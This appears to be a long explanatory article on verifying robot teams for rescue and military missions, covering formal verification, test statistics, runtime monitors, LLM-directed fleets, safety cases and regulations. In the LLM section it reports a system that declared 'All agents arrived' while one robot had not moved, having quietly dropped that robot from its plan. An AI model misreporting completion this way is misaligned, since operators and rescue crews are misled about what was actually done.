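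Simulation might have missed the problem too. Five runs will all finish without a collision about 8% of the time if collisions happen in 40% of runs, and about 95% of the time if they happen in 1% of runs. The model checker needs to find only one possible sequence of events that leads to a collision, however unlikely.

For the same reason, the simulations only weakly support the safe results. Even if all 15 successful runs had used the same settings, the true failure rate could have been as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

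### What Trinh and colleagues checked

They checked three properties: the robots never collide, they don't get stuck, and they all reach their destinations. The formula for the last property requires only that all the robots arrive in at least one possible run. A rescue team would want them to arrive in every run, or at least with a high probability.

It is also unclear how much the collision check covered. The paper describes an instruction that stops the search as soon as all the robots have arrived, but also says that the search covered every reachable state in the safe cases. Both can be true only if the researchers turned off that instruction or searched for collisions separately. Otherwise, a collision could still occur in a run that the software never examined.

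Each result also applies only to one set of starting points, destinations, speeds and waiting times. Fixing these values is one reason the software had to search only about 20,000 states instead of 3.2 × 10²¹. If an operator sends a robot to a different room, the engineers need a new check or a proof that covers all destinations.

Checking more robots quickly becomes difficult. Trinh and colleagues checked ten on a larger grid, with 434,615 states, by keeping the robots' paths within a 50-by-50 area. With longer paths or more robots, their laptop ran out of memory. Storing each robot's full route used most of the memory, so representing routes more compactly could help.

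The remaining gap is between the model and the code. The researchers wrote both by hand and compared them in selected cases. When a simulation showed a collision that the model had missed, they made the model more detailed. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but some of the agreement then comes from adjusting the model to match. A stronger test would compare the model and the code in new cases after the adjustments had ended.

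The simulation also generated its own laser data, and the study used no physical robots. If the model and the simulation both assume that a laser detects every wall, their agreement can't show that it would do so in smoke. Trinh and colleagues want future tools to generate the model and the code from a common description, with a proof that the two match. This would prevent copying errors, but the description could still be wrong about the building.

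### Including people in the model

A robot team's safety often depends on what its operator does. In *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations*, Webster, Dennis and colleagues (2020) applied formal verification to models of astronauts working with rovers. They wrote the models in Brahms, a language for describing how people and software agents work together. This lets engineers check the person's and the robot's actions together.

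The result depends heavily on how the model describes the operator. Suppose a robot needs the operator's approval before it enters an area where another robot has stopped reporting. If the modelled operator always answers within ten seconds, the model checker can prove that the robot never waits longer than that. But the CSIRO operators took more than a minute, on average, just to look at an object that a robot had detected.

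A better model would let the operator answer late or not at all. The model checker would then find a run in which the robot waits forever. Engineers could add a rule that sends the robot back to the stairs after 60 seconds without an answer, and prove that it never waits longer, whatever the operator does.

The modelled operator should not have complete freedom, because the checker would then report every accident that an operator could cause by deliberately driving two robots into each other. Engineers have to decide which operator mistakes the team should withstand, and interviews and field trials can help.

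More recent models for other settings have begun to include human behaviour. Chakraborty and colleagues describe service-robot work that models people, robots and their decisions together and uses statistical model checking to estimate the chance of mission success. Such estimates would be especially useful for assessing workload, where the probability that an operator misses an alert matters more than whether a miss is possible.

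### When robots fail together

A model can also give a false result if it treats failures as independent when they are not. Suppose a team has five robots and needs at least three to finish a mission. Each robot has a 0.9 chance of surviving. If failures are independent, the probability of success is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five robots survive. The risk of mission failure is about 0.86%.

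Now add a 2% chance of a shared fault that stops every robot, such as a software error triggered by thick dust. The mission succeeds only if this fault does not occur and at least three robots survive the other risks:

0.98 × 0.991 ≈ 0.972.

The risk of failure is now about 2.8%, more than three times as high. Most of it comes from the shared fault, which extra robots can't reduce:

| Team | Risk of failure without a shared fault | Risk with a shared fault |
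|---|---|---|
| Five robots, 2% chance of a shared fault | 0.86% | 2.84% |
| Seven robots, 2% chance of a shared fault | 0.02% | 2.02% |
| Five robots, 1% chance of a shared fault | 0.86% | 1.85% |

Halving the chance of the shared fault helps more than adding two robots. Engineers might do this by giving some robots different software or sensors, so that dust is less likely to stop them all.

Testing robots one at a time would not reveal the problem. Suppose each robot survives 90% of its individual tests, with the 2% shared fault already counted among its failures. The team's risk of failure would then be about 2.5%, still nearly three times the figure for independent failures, yet each robot's individual survival rate would be 90% in both cases. To tell the difference, engineers would need to check whether robots fail on the same missions or examine their design for a common cause.

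A probabilistic model checker would correctly calculate 0.991 for a model with independent failures and 0.972 for one with the shared fault, but it can't determine which model fits the engineers' robots.

Both calculations also assume that a robot either works or stops completely. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes research in which partial failures caused more trouble than total ones. For example, if a robot using the alpha algorithm had a failed motor but a working radio, its neighbours would still count it as part of the swarm and might stay near it instead of searching.

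### Assumptions behind the proof

If the proof is correct, its conclusion is certain for the model. It applies to the real team only as far as the model's assumptions hold. The Timed Rebeca model was a demonstration and wasn't meant for a disaster site, but its assumptions show what a rescue service would have to check:

| Assumption in the model | What could break it in a rescue or military mission |
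|---|---|
| Laser scans detect the obstacles around a robot | Smoke or dust blocks the laser |
| The map is correct, and only the robots move | A ceiling collapses, or a firefighter walks in |
| Every robot can reach the map server | A concrete wall blocks the radio signal |
| Robots move at their set speeds | Tracks slip on loose rubble |
| Position reports are genuine | An enemy sends false ones |

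Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between a modelled environment and the real one the "reality gap". Engineers can narrow it by adding details such as radio failures, but each addition increases the number of states in the model. They also can't add a hazard that nobody has thought of. Leahy and colleagues therefore call for ways to detect when a model no longer matches the system or its surroundings. They distinguish this mismatch from a robot leaving the conditions it was designed for. For instance, a robot may be inside a building of the type and size it was designed for, while its model is wrong about how the floors behave when wet.

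Engineers need to model adversaries differently from random faults. A 2% chance of losing radio contact may be a good estimate for a building, but an enemy can choose to jam the signal when two robots are about to meet. Engineers can instead let the modelled radio fail at any moment and for any length of time. If they can prove that the robots still never collide, the proof covers every pattern of jamming.

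Engineers might prove that the drones in a swarm like Perdix never leave their permitted box. But if the drones work out their positions from satellite signals, the proof covers only their estimated positions, unless the engineers also modelled false signals. An enemy who shifted those estimates by 500 metres could lead the swarm outside the box while every drone's software still placed it inside.

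## Simulation, physical tests and monitoring during missions

Engineers could catch an error like this by flying a few real drones and tracking them with ground cameras, which don't depend on satellite signals. These tests are part of the corroborative approach, in which engineers check the same requirement with a formal model, simulations and real robots, and compare the results. If the results don't match, engineers look for the cause in the model, the test or the requirement, correct it and check again.

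### One robot and a table leg

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2020) describes the forerunner of this work on swarms, a study in which a humanoid robot passed a table leg to a person. The robot was allowed to let go only when its sensors showed that the person was looking at the leg, had a hand on it and was pulling gently. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed.

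| | First success rate | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% | 87.8% |
| Real robot, ten volunteers | 88% | No change |

The first model left out the chance that the robot would drop the leg, and it allowed repeated sensor readings until one was correct. In the first simulation, the robot dropped the leg too often. The researchers corrected both the model and the simulation with failure rates from the real trials, so some of the later agreement comes from that adjustment, as it did for Trinh and colleagues. Still, anyone who had relied on the first model would have approved a robot that did not meet its target.

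Simulation and physical tests also disagreed because of how one requirement was worded. The requirement "If the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object" held in every simulation that tested it, but the real robot broke it in 10 of 98 trials. The simulation's check counted the person as ready only when the sensors registered them as ready, so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

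Simulations and real trials also revealed different problems. The software crashed once in 500 simulations but never in 100 real trials. If the true crash rate is 1 in 500, there is an 82% chance that 100 trials will include no crash. Real people came within 10 cm of the robot, but the simulated person never did, so the simulations could not check the speed limit that applied at that distance.

### Five robots in a cloakroom

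Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, applied the approach to robots that fetch items in a public cloakroom. Five robots wandered at random around an arena 3.7 metres square, looking for three carriers to take to a delivery area. The study used these safety requirements:

- No robot may enter the red zone in front of the fire exit at any time.
- No more than one robot may enter the amber zone around the red zone at any time.
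- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. A robot counts as stationary if it hasn't moved for more than ten seconds.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one that included physics, and five with real robots. They used data from both simulators to build formal models, and checked about 55 properties. The simulations and the real robots all broke the fire-exit rule, but by different amounts:

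| Average time in a 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The simple simulator gave even more optimistic results. In the model built from its data, a robot was in the red zone for only 14 of 200 time steps, compared with 46 for the detailed simulator. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to small inaccuracies that build up during a trial and to differences in how the robots wander, avoid obstacles and work out their positions. Five real trials are too few to show how much of the differences was due to chance. The tracking cameras also lost sight of robots, for example when they were under a carrier, and 10% to 21% of the position data was missing.

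The real time was 1.6 times the detailed simulation's time for the red zone but four times for two or more robots in the amber zone, so engineers could not correct the simulation by multiplying its results by a single constant.

The formal models also add less independent evidence than a separate method would, because the researchers built them from simulation data and any error in the simulations would carry over. The real robots provided the independent check, but the researchers did not use them to test the rule about stationary robots. In a swarm of five, that rule does not allow even one robot to stand still for long, since one is 20% of the swarm. In a swarm of 100, nine could stand still, so a result for five robots is weak evidence about a larger swarm.

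A fire service could use the same method with a keep-clear zone around a stairwell door. It could compare how long robots spend in the zone in simulations and in drills. A buffer zone would give warning before a robot blocked the door. The cloakroom's numbers would not apply, because its floor was flat, its exit never moved, and the robots recognised walls and one another by printed tags. After an earthquake, the only safe exit may change during the mission.

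The rule about stationary robots could do harm in a rescue. *Long-term area coverage and radio relay positioning using swarms of UAVs* (2018) gives the example of a drone that can't leave its position because it is helping or talking to survivors. Average results from random trials would also be a poor guide on a battlefield, because an enemy could place obstacles that steer the robots towards the exit.

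### How many missions are enough?

A single trial can show that a swarm breaks a rule that applies "at any time". Showing that a team rarely fails takes much longer. If the probability of failure is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%, engineers need enough missions that a team with a 1% failure probability would have at most a 5% chance of completing them all:

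0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07.

Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same example and rounds the answer up to 299.

| Missions without a failure | Highest likely failure probability (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even if all twelve missions in the CSIRO comparison had succeeded, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure would have been about 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 missions without a failure, or 75 days at CSIRO's pace of four missions a day.

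A good team can easily fail such a test. One with a true failure probability of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 299 missions without a failure. Engineers could instead support the same claim by planning for 473 missions and allowing one failure. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test methods, criticises a popular rule of thumb for a similar weakness. Under this rule, the test lasts three times the required average time between failures and allows one failure. A system twice as reliable as required would fail this test 44% of the time.

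The calculation also assumes that the missions are independent and resemble future ones. Suppose a team fails in 0.5% of missions in car parks and 10% in smoke. If one mission in five is in smoke and the rest are in car parks, the overall failure probability is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%. Testing the team only in car parks would not reveal this, even if it completed 299 missions without a failure.

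A software update raises a similar problem, because earlier missions tested a different system. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, studied 20 simulated robots that take orders in plain language. All 18 runs in their main series succeeded, but in one group of five, two runs replaced earlier ones in which the robots finished only four of their five tasks. The researchers had changed the software in between. In that group, the old software therefore had three successes and two failures, while the new software had two runs, both successful, which is compatible with a failure probability of up to 78%. Tuzov and colleagues disclose the replacements and say that the 18 runs can't provide an overall success rate.

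Engineers can sometimes reuse earlier test evidence after an update. If the update changes only the colour of a map icon, most of the evidence about navigation should still apply, but a change to how robots divide up tasks could affect almost any part of the mission. Engineers have to justify which results still count and rerun the other tests.

Simulation can help estimate how often missions will fail. If 10,000 simulated missions finish without a failure, the failure probability in the simulation is probably below 0.03%. The real probability could be much higher. For example, if dust blinds the sensors in 2% of real missions and the simulation leaves out dust, more runs won't reveal the problem.

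Real missions can be more useful for testing the simulation than for counting failures, because a small number of missions, such as twelve, can't show that failures are rare. Before each mission, engineers could record the simulation's predictions for travel times, lost messages and distances between robots, then compare them with the results. Even with twelve missions, they could find, for example, that the simulated robots keep a metre farther apart than the real ones. Engineers can also use simulation to find the hardest cases and spend their limited field time on those.

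### Monitors and backup controllers

Some failures will still appear for the first time on a real mission, so engineers also install runtime monitors. As Bollig explains in *Runtime Verification* (2026), monitoring doesn't need a complete model of the system, so it also works on software whose inner workings are hidden. A monitor for the operator's map could start a two-second timer whenever a robot changes task and raise an alarm if the map doesn't show the new destination before the timer runs out.

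Requirements need deadlines if they are to be monitored during a mission. If a robot must "eventually" report a survivor, a monitor can never raise an alarm, because the report might still come. Monitoring a team is harder, since a rule about the distance between robots requires data from several of them. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) reports a laboratory test with one robot and leaves teams to future work.

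An alarm is of little use unless something can respond in time. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a design called Simplex, in which a capable but unverified controller runs the robot and a monitor switches to a simple, verified backup when the robot gets close to an unsafe state. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup only needs to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It therefore doesn't have to be able to finish the mission.

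A monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Suppose a ground robot is moving towards a firefighter at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop, plus 0.4 metres if switching takes 0.2 seconds. On a wet floor that halves its braking, it needs 2.4 metres, so a monitor set to switch at 1.4 metres would act a metre too late. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by working out during the mission which states the backup can recover from in the current conditions.

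*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor for search and rescue drones. It would run on separate hardware on each drone and check the motors, battery, navigation and radio. In the paper's example, the monitor detects a motor fault within 50 milliseconds and limits the drone's speed within 100 milliseconds. News of the fault reaches the other drones within 200 milliseconds, and they can then take over the faulty drone's search area.

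The design target is fewer than one uncontrolled crash per 10 million flight hours, but the researchers have not yet built or flown the system. If the flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours, the monitor must catch more than 99.91% of those failures. To demonstrate this detection rate at 95% confidence, engineers would have to introduce 3,328 representative faults and have the monitor catch them all.

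Giacomossi and colleagues leave out the risk of a second failure while a damaged drone flies home. They calculate its probability as up to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and describe this as below the limit of 10⁻⁷, but it is 170 times the limit. The omission does no harm if first faults are rare. If one occurs every 10,000 hours, both failures would happen on the same flight at a rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if motors fail every 100 hours, the rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which exceeds the limit.

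### When a drone loses contact

The same proposal includes a rule for lost communication. Suppose drone C is one of five drones searching around the apartment block:

1. The drones regularly send one another a short message called a heartbeat. C's monitor records when the last one arrived.
2. If too much time passes without a heartbeat, or the signal becomes too weak, the monitor marks C's communications as failed and orders it back to base.
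3. C flies home if it can still navigate and control its flight. Otherwise, it makes an emergency landing.
4. The other drones notice that C's heartbeats have stopped, remove it from the team and divide up its search area.
5. C returns at an altitude reserved for it, which reduces the risk of a collision if the whole swarm returns at once.

If the drones lose only the ground station, they can keep working as long as they can still reach one another.

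The team should wait until C has had time to leave its area before reassigning it. Suppose C turns back after ten seconds without a heartbeat, but the others reassign its area after five. For five seconds, a neighbour could be flying into the area while C is still searching it. If each flies towards the other at 10 metres per second, the gap between them will shrink by 100 metres in that time.

Returning home can also spread the failure. If C was relaying messages for two drones behind it, its departure cuts them off, and they go home too. If a ground relay linking the whole swarm failed, every drone could return at once. Reserved altitudes would help keep returning drones apart outdoors, but 100 drones spaced 10 metres apart vertically would need almost a kilometre of height, and the apartment block would have no room for reserved altitudes inside.

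Stopping can cause other problems, since a hovering drone uses up its battery and a ground robot that stops in a stairwell can block the rescue crew. *A Communication-Efficient Digital Twin Framework for PSO-Based Swarm Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance* (2024) proposes that a drone keep moving at random through nearby free space, which may help it regain contact but makes its position harder for its teammates to estimate. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) points out that drones need to know their neighbours' states to keep a safe distance, and that interrupted links are normal in real use.

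Drones that can sense one another directly depend less on the radio. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) proves that drones in such a swarm never collide, however many drop out or join, provided that new drones appear at a safe distance and each drone's avoidance software finds a safe move at every step. In the model, a destroyed drone disappears, but a real one could fall onto a drone or a person below.

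A better rule for the apartment block would depend on each robot's job. A robot with a survivor could stay, and a relay robot could wait until the drones that need it have passed. The others could leave one at a time.

### Robot teams directed by language models

In several systems from 2026, the unverified part is a language model that turns an operator's order into a plan. Researchers usually put a checker between the model and the robots. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) requires the model's output to pass a motion-safety check before either of two robots acts on it. In *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026), a geometric checker finds conflicts between planned paths and returns them to the language models to replan. The researchers tried the second method in simulation and on small drones.

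*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used formal rules to control the order of tasks, such as requiring robots to rescue casualties before fighting major fires. A language model then broke each task into steps, such as finding and fetching water. In simulated emergencies at a chemical plant, 40 robots completed 96% of their tasks, compared with 76% for the best alternative. In a 16 by 14 metre model plant, eight real robots with three operators completed eight tasks in ten minutes.

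The formal checks cover the order of tasks and whether robots start joint tasks together. The general rule for emergencies is that the robots must eventually make the required response to any event they observe. The rule sets no deadline, and a casualty the cameras miss triggers no response. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume reliable physical actions and unbroken communication. A motion-capture system, which a disaster site would lack, helped their real robots find their positions.

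People did much of the remaining checking. Without human verification, the average score for plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9. In the trial with real robots, each operator intervened about 16 times in ten minutes. According to the paper's abstract, the system reduced physiological stress by 49%, but in the results that figure comes from a workload questionnaire completed by 18 volunteers, and the reported reduction in stress is 11.2%.

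*Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rescue team in a city with a spreading fire. Over five runs, the team rescued 98% of civilians, compared with 89% for the strongest alternative. The plan checker confirmed that each action existed, had the right inputs and named a region on the map, and that no tasks were waiting for each other in a circle, but it could not assess whether the plan was sensible. In one alternative system, the language model repeatedly decided that further exploration was unnecessary because the robots had seen every region once, although civilians were still appearing and moving around. That system rescued only 32.5% of civilians.

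Each step in this simulation represented 100 seconds, which is far too coarse to show robots colliding in a street. Mendoza and colleagues leave testing on real robots and changing orders during a mission to future work.

A formal check can miss a misunderstanding of the task. *SafeInferCom* (2026) states that its formal plan checker does not cover misreadings of the task, omissions from the model, or failures of perception and physical execution. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes some systems in which a language model also writes the formal rules. Suppose an operator orders the robots to stay away from the gas main, meaning at least ten metres, but the language model writes a rule that requires only one metre. The checker would then approve a route two metres from the pipe.

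Tuzov and colleagues recorded examples of this gap in their simulated fleet. In one, an operator asked for robots in a column, but the language model produced a plan that put them side by side. The plan passed the format check, and the robots took up the wrong formation. The path planner then rejected their next move, but only because it found no route.

In another run, the software reported "All agents arrived" while one of the requested robots was still at its starting point. The system had replanned without that robot and then checked only the others. In the apartment block, a report like this could lead the operator to tell the crew that the robots had searched every room. The software should therefore check completion against the operator's original order and list any robot or room it has dropped from the plan.

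## Safety cases and official rules for rescue and military use

In a safety case, engineers explain how their evidence is meant to show that a system is safe enough to use, so that someone with the power to refuse approval can look for gaps. The evidence for a fire service's robots might include simulation results, a proof about collisions and a few dozen drill records, none of which is enough alone. Fixing a known fault, such as software that wrongly reported "All agents arrived", would not be enough either.

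### A small safety case

Suppose the service wants approval to use its five robots in buildings like the apartment block. Its engineers start with the claim that when a robot loses contact, the operator will not tell a crew that an unsearched room has been searched.

They argue that an operator can mistake an unsearched room for a searched one either because the display wrongly marks it as searched or because the operator misreads a correct display. The mistake is therefore rare if both of these errors are rare.

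The engineers cut a robot's radio link 299 times during drills, and the display never marks a room wrongly. They also freeze the screen 300 times and ask operators which rooms are still unsearched, and the operators get two answers wrong. At 95% confidence, the display's error rate is below 1% and the operators' is below about 2.1%. Adding the two gives a limit of about three mistakes per 100 lost contacts. This claim is much weaker than the original, and a service that loses contact 50 times a year could make one or two of these mistakes annually.

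The engineers should also state their doubts. Here, all the drills took place in a dry training building. In smoke, a robot might drive through a room, detect nothing and mark the room as searched.

| Part of the safety case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 3 in 100 lost contacts lead the operator to report an unsearched room as searched |
| Argument | The mistake needs either a wrong display or a misread one, and both are rare |
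| Evidence | 299 drills without a display error, and 2 wrong answers to 300 questions |
| Doubt | Nobody has tested the robots in smoke |

The service could run more drills in smoke or approve the robots only for clear air. It could also change the label on the display from "searched" to "visited", which is cheaper but gives the crew less information.

The engineers' argument also omits the possibility that the operator reads the display correctly but the crew mishears the message over the radio, so no number of display tests would reveal this problem.

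According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, regulators at the Manchester workshop on inspection robots also wanted a safety case to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, give evidence for fallback modes as well as normal operation, and include measures against foreseeable misuse by operators. The regulators wanted tests to show that the safety system is independent of the AI. In the small safety case, this would rule out using the same image-recognition software both to search a room and to confirm that the robot had searched it.

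A safety case can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Such an assumption is harder to make when the safety case states each doubt and names a person responsible for resolving it.

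### Six stages for a swarm

ISO's robot standards cover the safety of individual robots but not what a swarm does as a whole. To fill this gap, Abeywickrama and colleagues developed AERoS, adapting guidance for machine learning from the University of York. The method has six stages, and each adds a piece of argument to the swarm's safety case:

1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the swarm, its surroundings and its hazards, such as robots blocking a path. They trace how one robot's failure could affect its neighbours and then the whole swarm.
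2. **Safety requirements.** They set limits for normal operation, for operation with faults and for the worst case. An expert reviews the limits, and the engineers try them in simulation.
3. **Data.** They decide what information each robot can use and which tests would represent real conditions.
4. **Behaviour.** They write or evolve rules for the individual robots, test whether the swarm does its job, and record the reasons for the design.
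5. **Verification.** They check each safety requirement with a suitable method. A broken wheel is hard to model, so physical tests or simulations may work better, while a probabilistic model can estimate how long robots stand still.
6. **Deployment.** They install the software on real robots, list how reality may differ from the earlier tests, and test again where they can shut down the whole swarm in an emergency.

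For example, engineers might discover in stage six that robots lose contact behind metal shelves, and then have to revise the data assumptions from stage three.

The researchers have tried AERoS on the public cloakroom whose robots later blocked the fire exit in tests. They left a complete worked example and other uses, such as monitoring fires outdoors, to future work. So there is evidence that engineers can apply parts of the method, but not that swarms built with it have fewer accidents.

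The cloakroom requirements include numerical limits of a kind that the firefighters and soldiers in the interview studies did not give. A trained person must monitor between 5 and 20 robots, and fewer than five may ask that person for help at once. Robots must stay below 0.5 metres per second within two metres of a trained worker, and below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a visitor. The researchers based the thresholds partly on what was realistic for the robots, so a service would still have to test whether one person can safely monitor 20 robots.

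Some of the numerical limits would be almost impossible to check. In normal operation, the swarm must have fewer than one high-speed collision a day. If a tenth of the robots lose all communication, collisions must increase by less than 0.1%. At about one collision a day, engineers would need to run the swarm for roughly 43,000 years with the fault and another 43,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1% increase. Simulation could shorten the testing, but only if it predicted collisions to within 0.1%.

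Other requirements would not suit a rescue. The cloakroom robots are allowed to work only on dry, smooth floors with steps no higher than half a centimetre. The people around them must also carry devices that tell the robots where they are, and a person buried under rubble has no such device. A rescue service could keep the six stages but would have to replace most of the limits.

### Standard tests for rescue robots

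Rescue services can already use standard tests to compare individual robots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led their development, and the standards body ASTM International publishes them. Each test measures one ability on its own, such as crossing a gap, climbing stairs, driving over uneven blocks, reading small symbols through the robot's camera or keeping a radio link around a corner. An operator typically repeats the task many times while a tester records the successes and the time taken.

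These tests are useful because they prevent manufacturers from choosing a staircase that suits their own robot. They also measure the robot and operator together, so a service can use the same apparatus to train its staff.

A good score is weaker evidence about a team than about a single robot. Suppose each of five robots climbs the test stairs 30 times without failing. At 95% confidence, each could still have a failure rate of up to about 9.5%. If all five had that rate and failed independently, a mission that required each robot to climb the stairs once would have a 39% chance of at least one failure there. The scores also wouldn't measure whether the other robots could get past the failed one or take over its assigned rooms.

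A service could build a team test from the same equipment. It might send three robots through the course, cut the radio link to one, and measure how long the other two take to cover its area. It could then ask the operator which parts remain unsearched. This would test the demands from the interviews more directly than adding another staircase to the course.

### One pilot and several drones

Under Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rule for small drones, one person may fly only one drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. The applicant must show that the proposed flights would be safe under the waiver's conditions, which in practice requires something close to a small safety case. In August 2025 the agency proposed a separate rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. It would place most of the responsibility on the organisation operating the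 drones, whose staff would supervise largely automated aircraft.

The European Union also requires operators to get authorisation for flights outside its low-risk category, usually based on a risk assessment. An authorisation covers the operation described in the application, so a service approved to fly four drones over a forest couldn't assume it was also allowed to fly them in a city street.

The OFFSET trials showed that the number of drones per pilot is, on its own, a poor measure of workload. A limit of one drone per pilot therefore makes more sense as a default that operators can exceed if they show that their software, training and response to lost contact are good enough.

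The US rules also apply only outdoors. In the apartment block, the Federal Aviation Administration would regulate a drone hovering outside a window but not one searching the stairwell. If the stairwell drone flew out through the window, one pilot could be responsible for two regulated aircraft. A safety case for the mission should therefore cover the whole team, even when the law covers only part of it.

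### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule doesn't require a person to approve every shot, because a commander may also exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time of an attack.

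To ensure predictability, the directive requires tests showing that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base against a sudden mass attack.

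These requirements set no maximum failure rate or minimum number of tests, and they include no separate rules for swarms. The same policy can therefore cover a single missile and a hundred drones, but testers have to decide what "as anticipated" means for a swarm. They could require the swarm to stay inside a set area, as with Perdix, or they could set the much harder requirement that the operator foresee which drone will attack which target.

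The directive may soon change. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarises a Washington Post report that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days. By late September the government had not published a new version.

The office that oversees operational testing has also shrunk by about half. In December 2024 it issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The following May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office was doing redundant work that the law did not require. The armed services still run their own tests, but the office now has fewer people to question the results, and a robot team that reassigns its tasks takes more work to assess than a single vehicle.

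### Who accepts a team's risk

The Pentagon's general standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012 and was revised in 2023. Engineers rate each hazard by how bad an accident would be and how likely it is, using the standard's example probabilities if they have no better scale. The two ratings together give a risk level, and more senior officials must approve higher risks.

The result for a robot team can depend on what the engineers count. Suppose each armed ground robot has a 0.05% chance over its service life of killing a friendly soldier through a fault, and faults in different robots are independent.

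| What the engineers count | Chance of a fatal accident | Example probability level | Risk level | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | 0.05% | Remote | Serious | The executive responsible for a group of programmes |
| A team of 100 | 4.9% | Probable | High | The service's chief acquisition official |

The robots are the same in both rows, but a more senior person has to accept the team's risk. Engineers can make the second calculation because the standard describes its probability levels for a fleet as well as for a single item. But a fleet may be just many copies of one machine, and counting copies doesn't reveal accidents caused by coordination, such as two robots each leaving a doorway for the other to guard.

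The standard also sorts software by how much control it has. The strictest category covers software that controls hazardous equipment without leaving anyone a chance to step in safely. If a failure of this software could kill someone, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth.

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School consider this inadequate for people working with highly autonomous machines. They write in *Beyond Human Error*, a project description from the school's robotics consortium, CRUSER, that current assurance methods such as MIL-STD-882E "do not rise to this challenge." Commanders remain responsible for what the machines do, so they will avoid systems they don't trust, however advanced. The researchers also argue that no method links the properties people want from the whole system to software requirements that engineers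 can formally verify, particularly for human-machine teams. They hope their work will inform a new version of the standard and guidance for approvals under Directive 3000.09.

The standard determines how much scrutiny dangerous software needs and lets engineers choose the method of analysis, so a defender could answer that it was never meant to supply one. Engineers could use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They would start with the accidents they want to prevent and work out what each controller, human or machine, must not do. They could then write the results in a formal language with a tool such as FRET.

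The claim that no method exists is too strong, because the steps exist. But people still have to transfer requirements between steps by hand, which can change their meaning, as happened in the catalogue of space requirements. The complaint that the standard leaves the hardest part to each project therefore seems fair. The project description is also an argument for further research, and it doesn't include an accident or a trial in which following the standard led to a bad approval.

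### Britain's third kind of safety

Britain's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry had adopted two years earlier. Among other things, systems must be demonstrably reliable, the relevant people must understand them well enough, and the ministry must define how people keep control throughout a system's life. These duties fall on organisations and don't set performance thresholds for robots, so each project still has to decide how reliable its system must be. The same principles apply to a single drone and a team of 20.

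People called duty holders make decisions about safety risks, and they must be more senior when more lives are at risk. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues explain in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* that the Royal Navy divides safety into two parts. Equipment authorities use safety cases to show that a machine is "safe to operate", while training authorities and commanding officers make sure that people "operate safely". British road safety is similarly divided between the car's roadworthiness certificate and the driver's licence.

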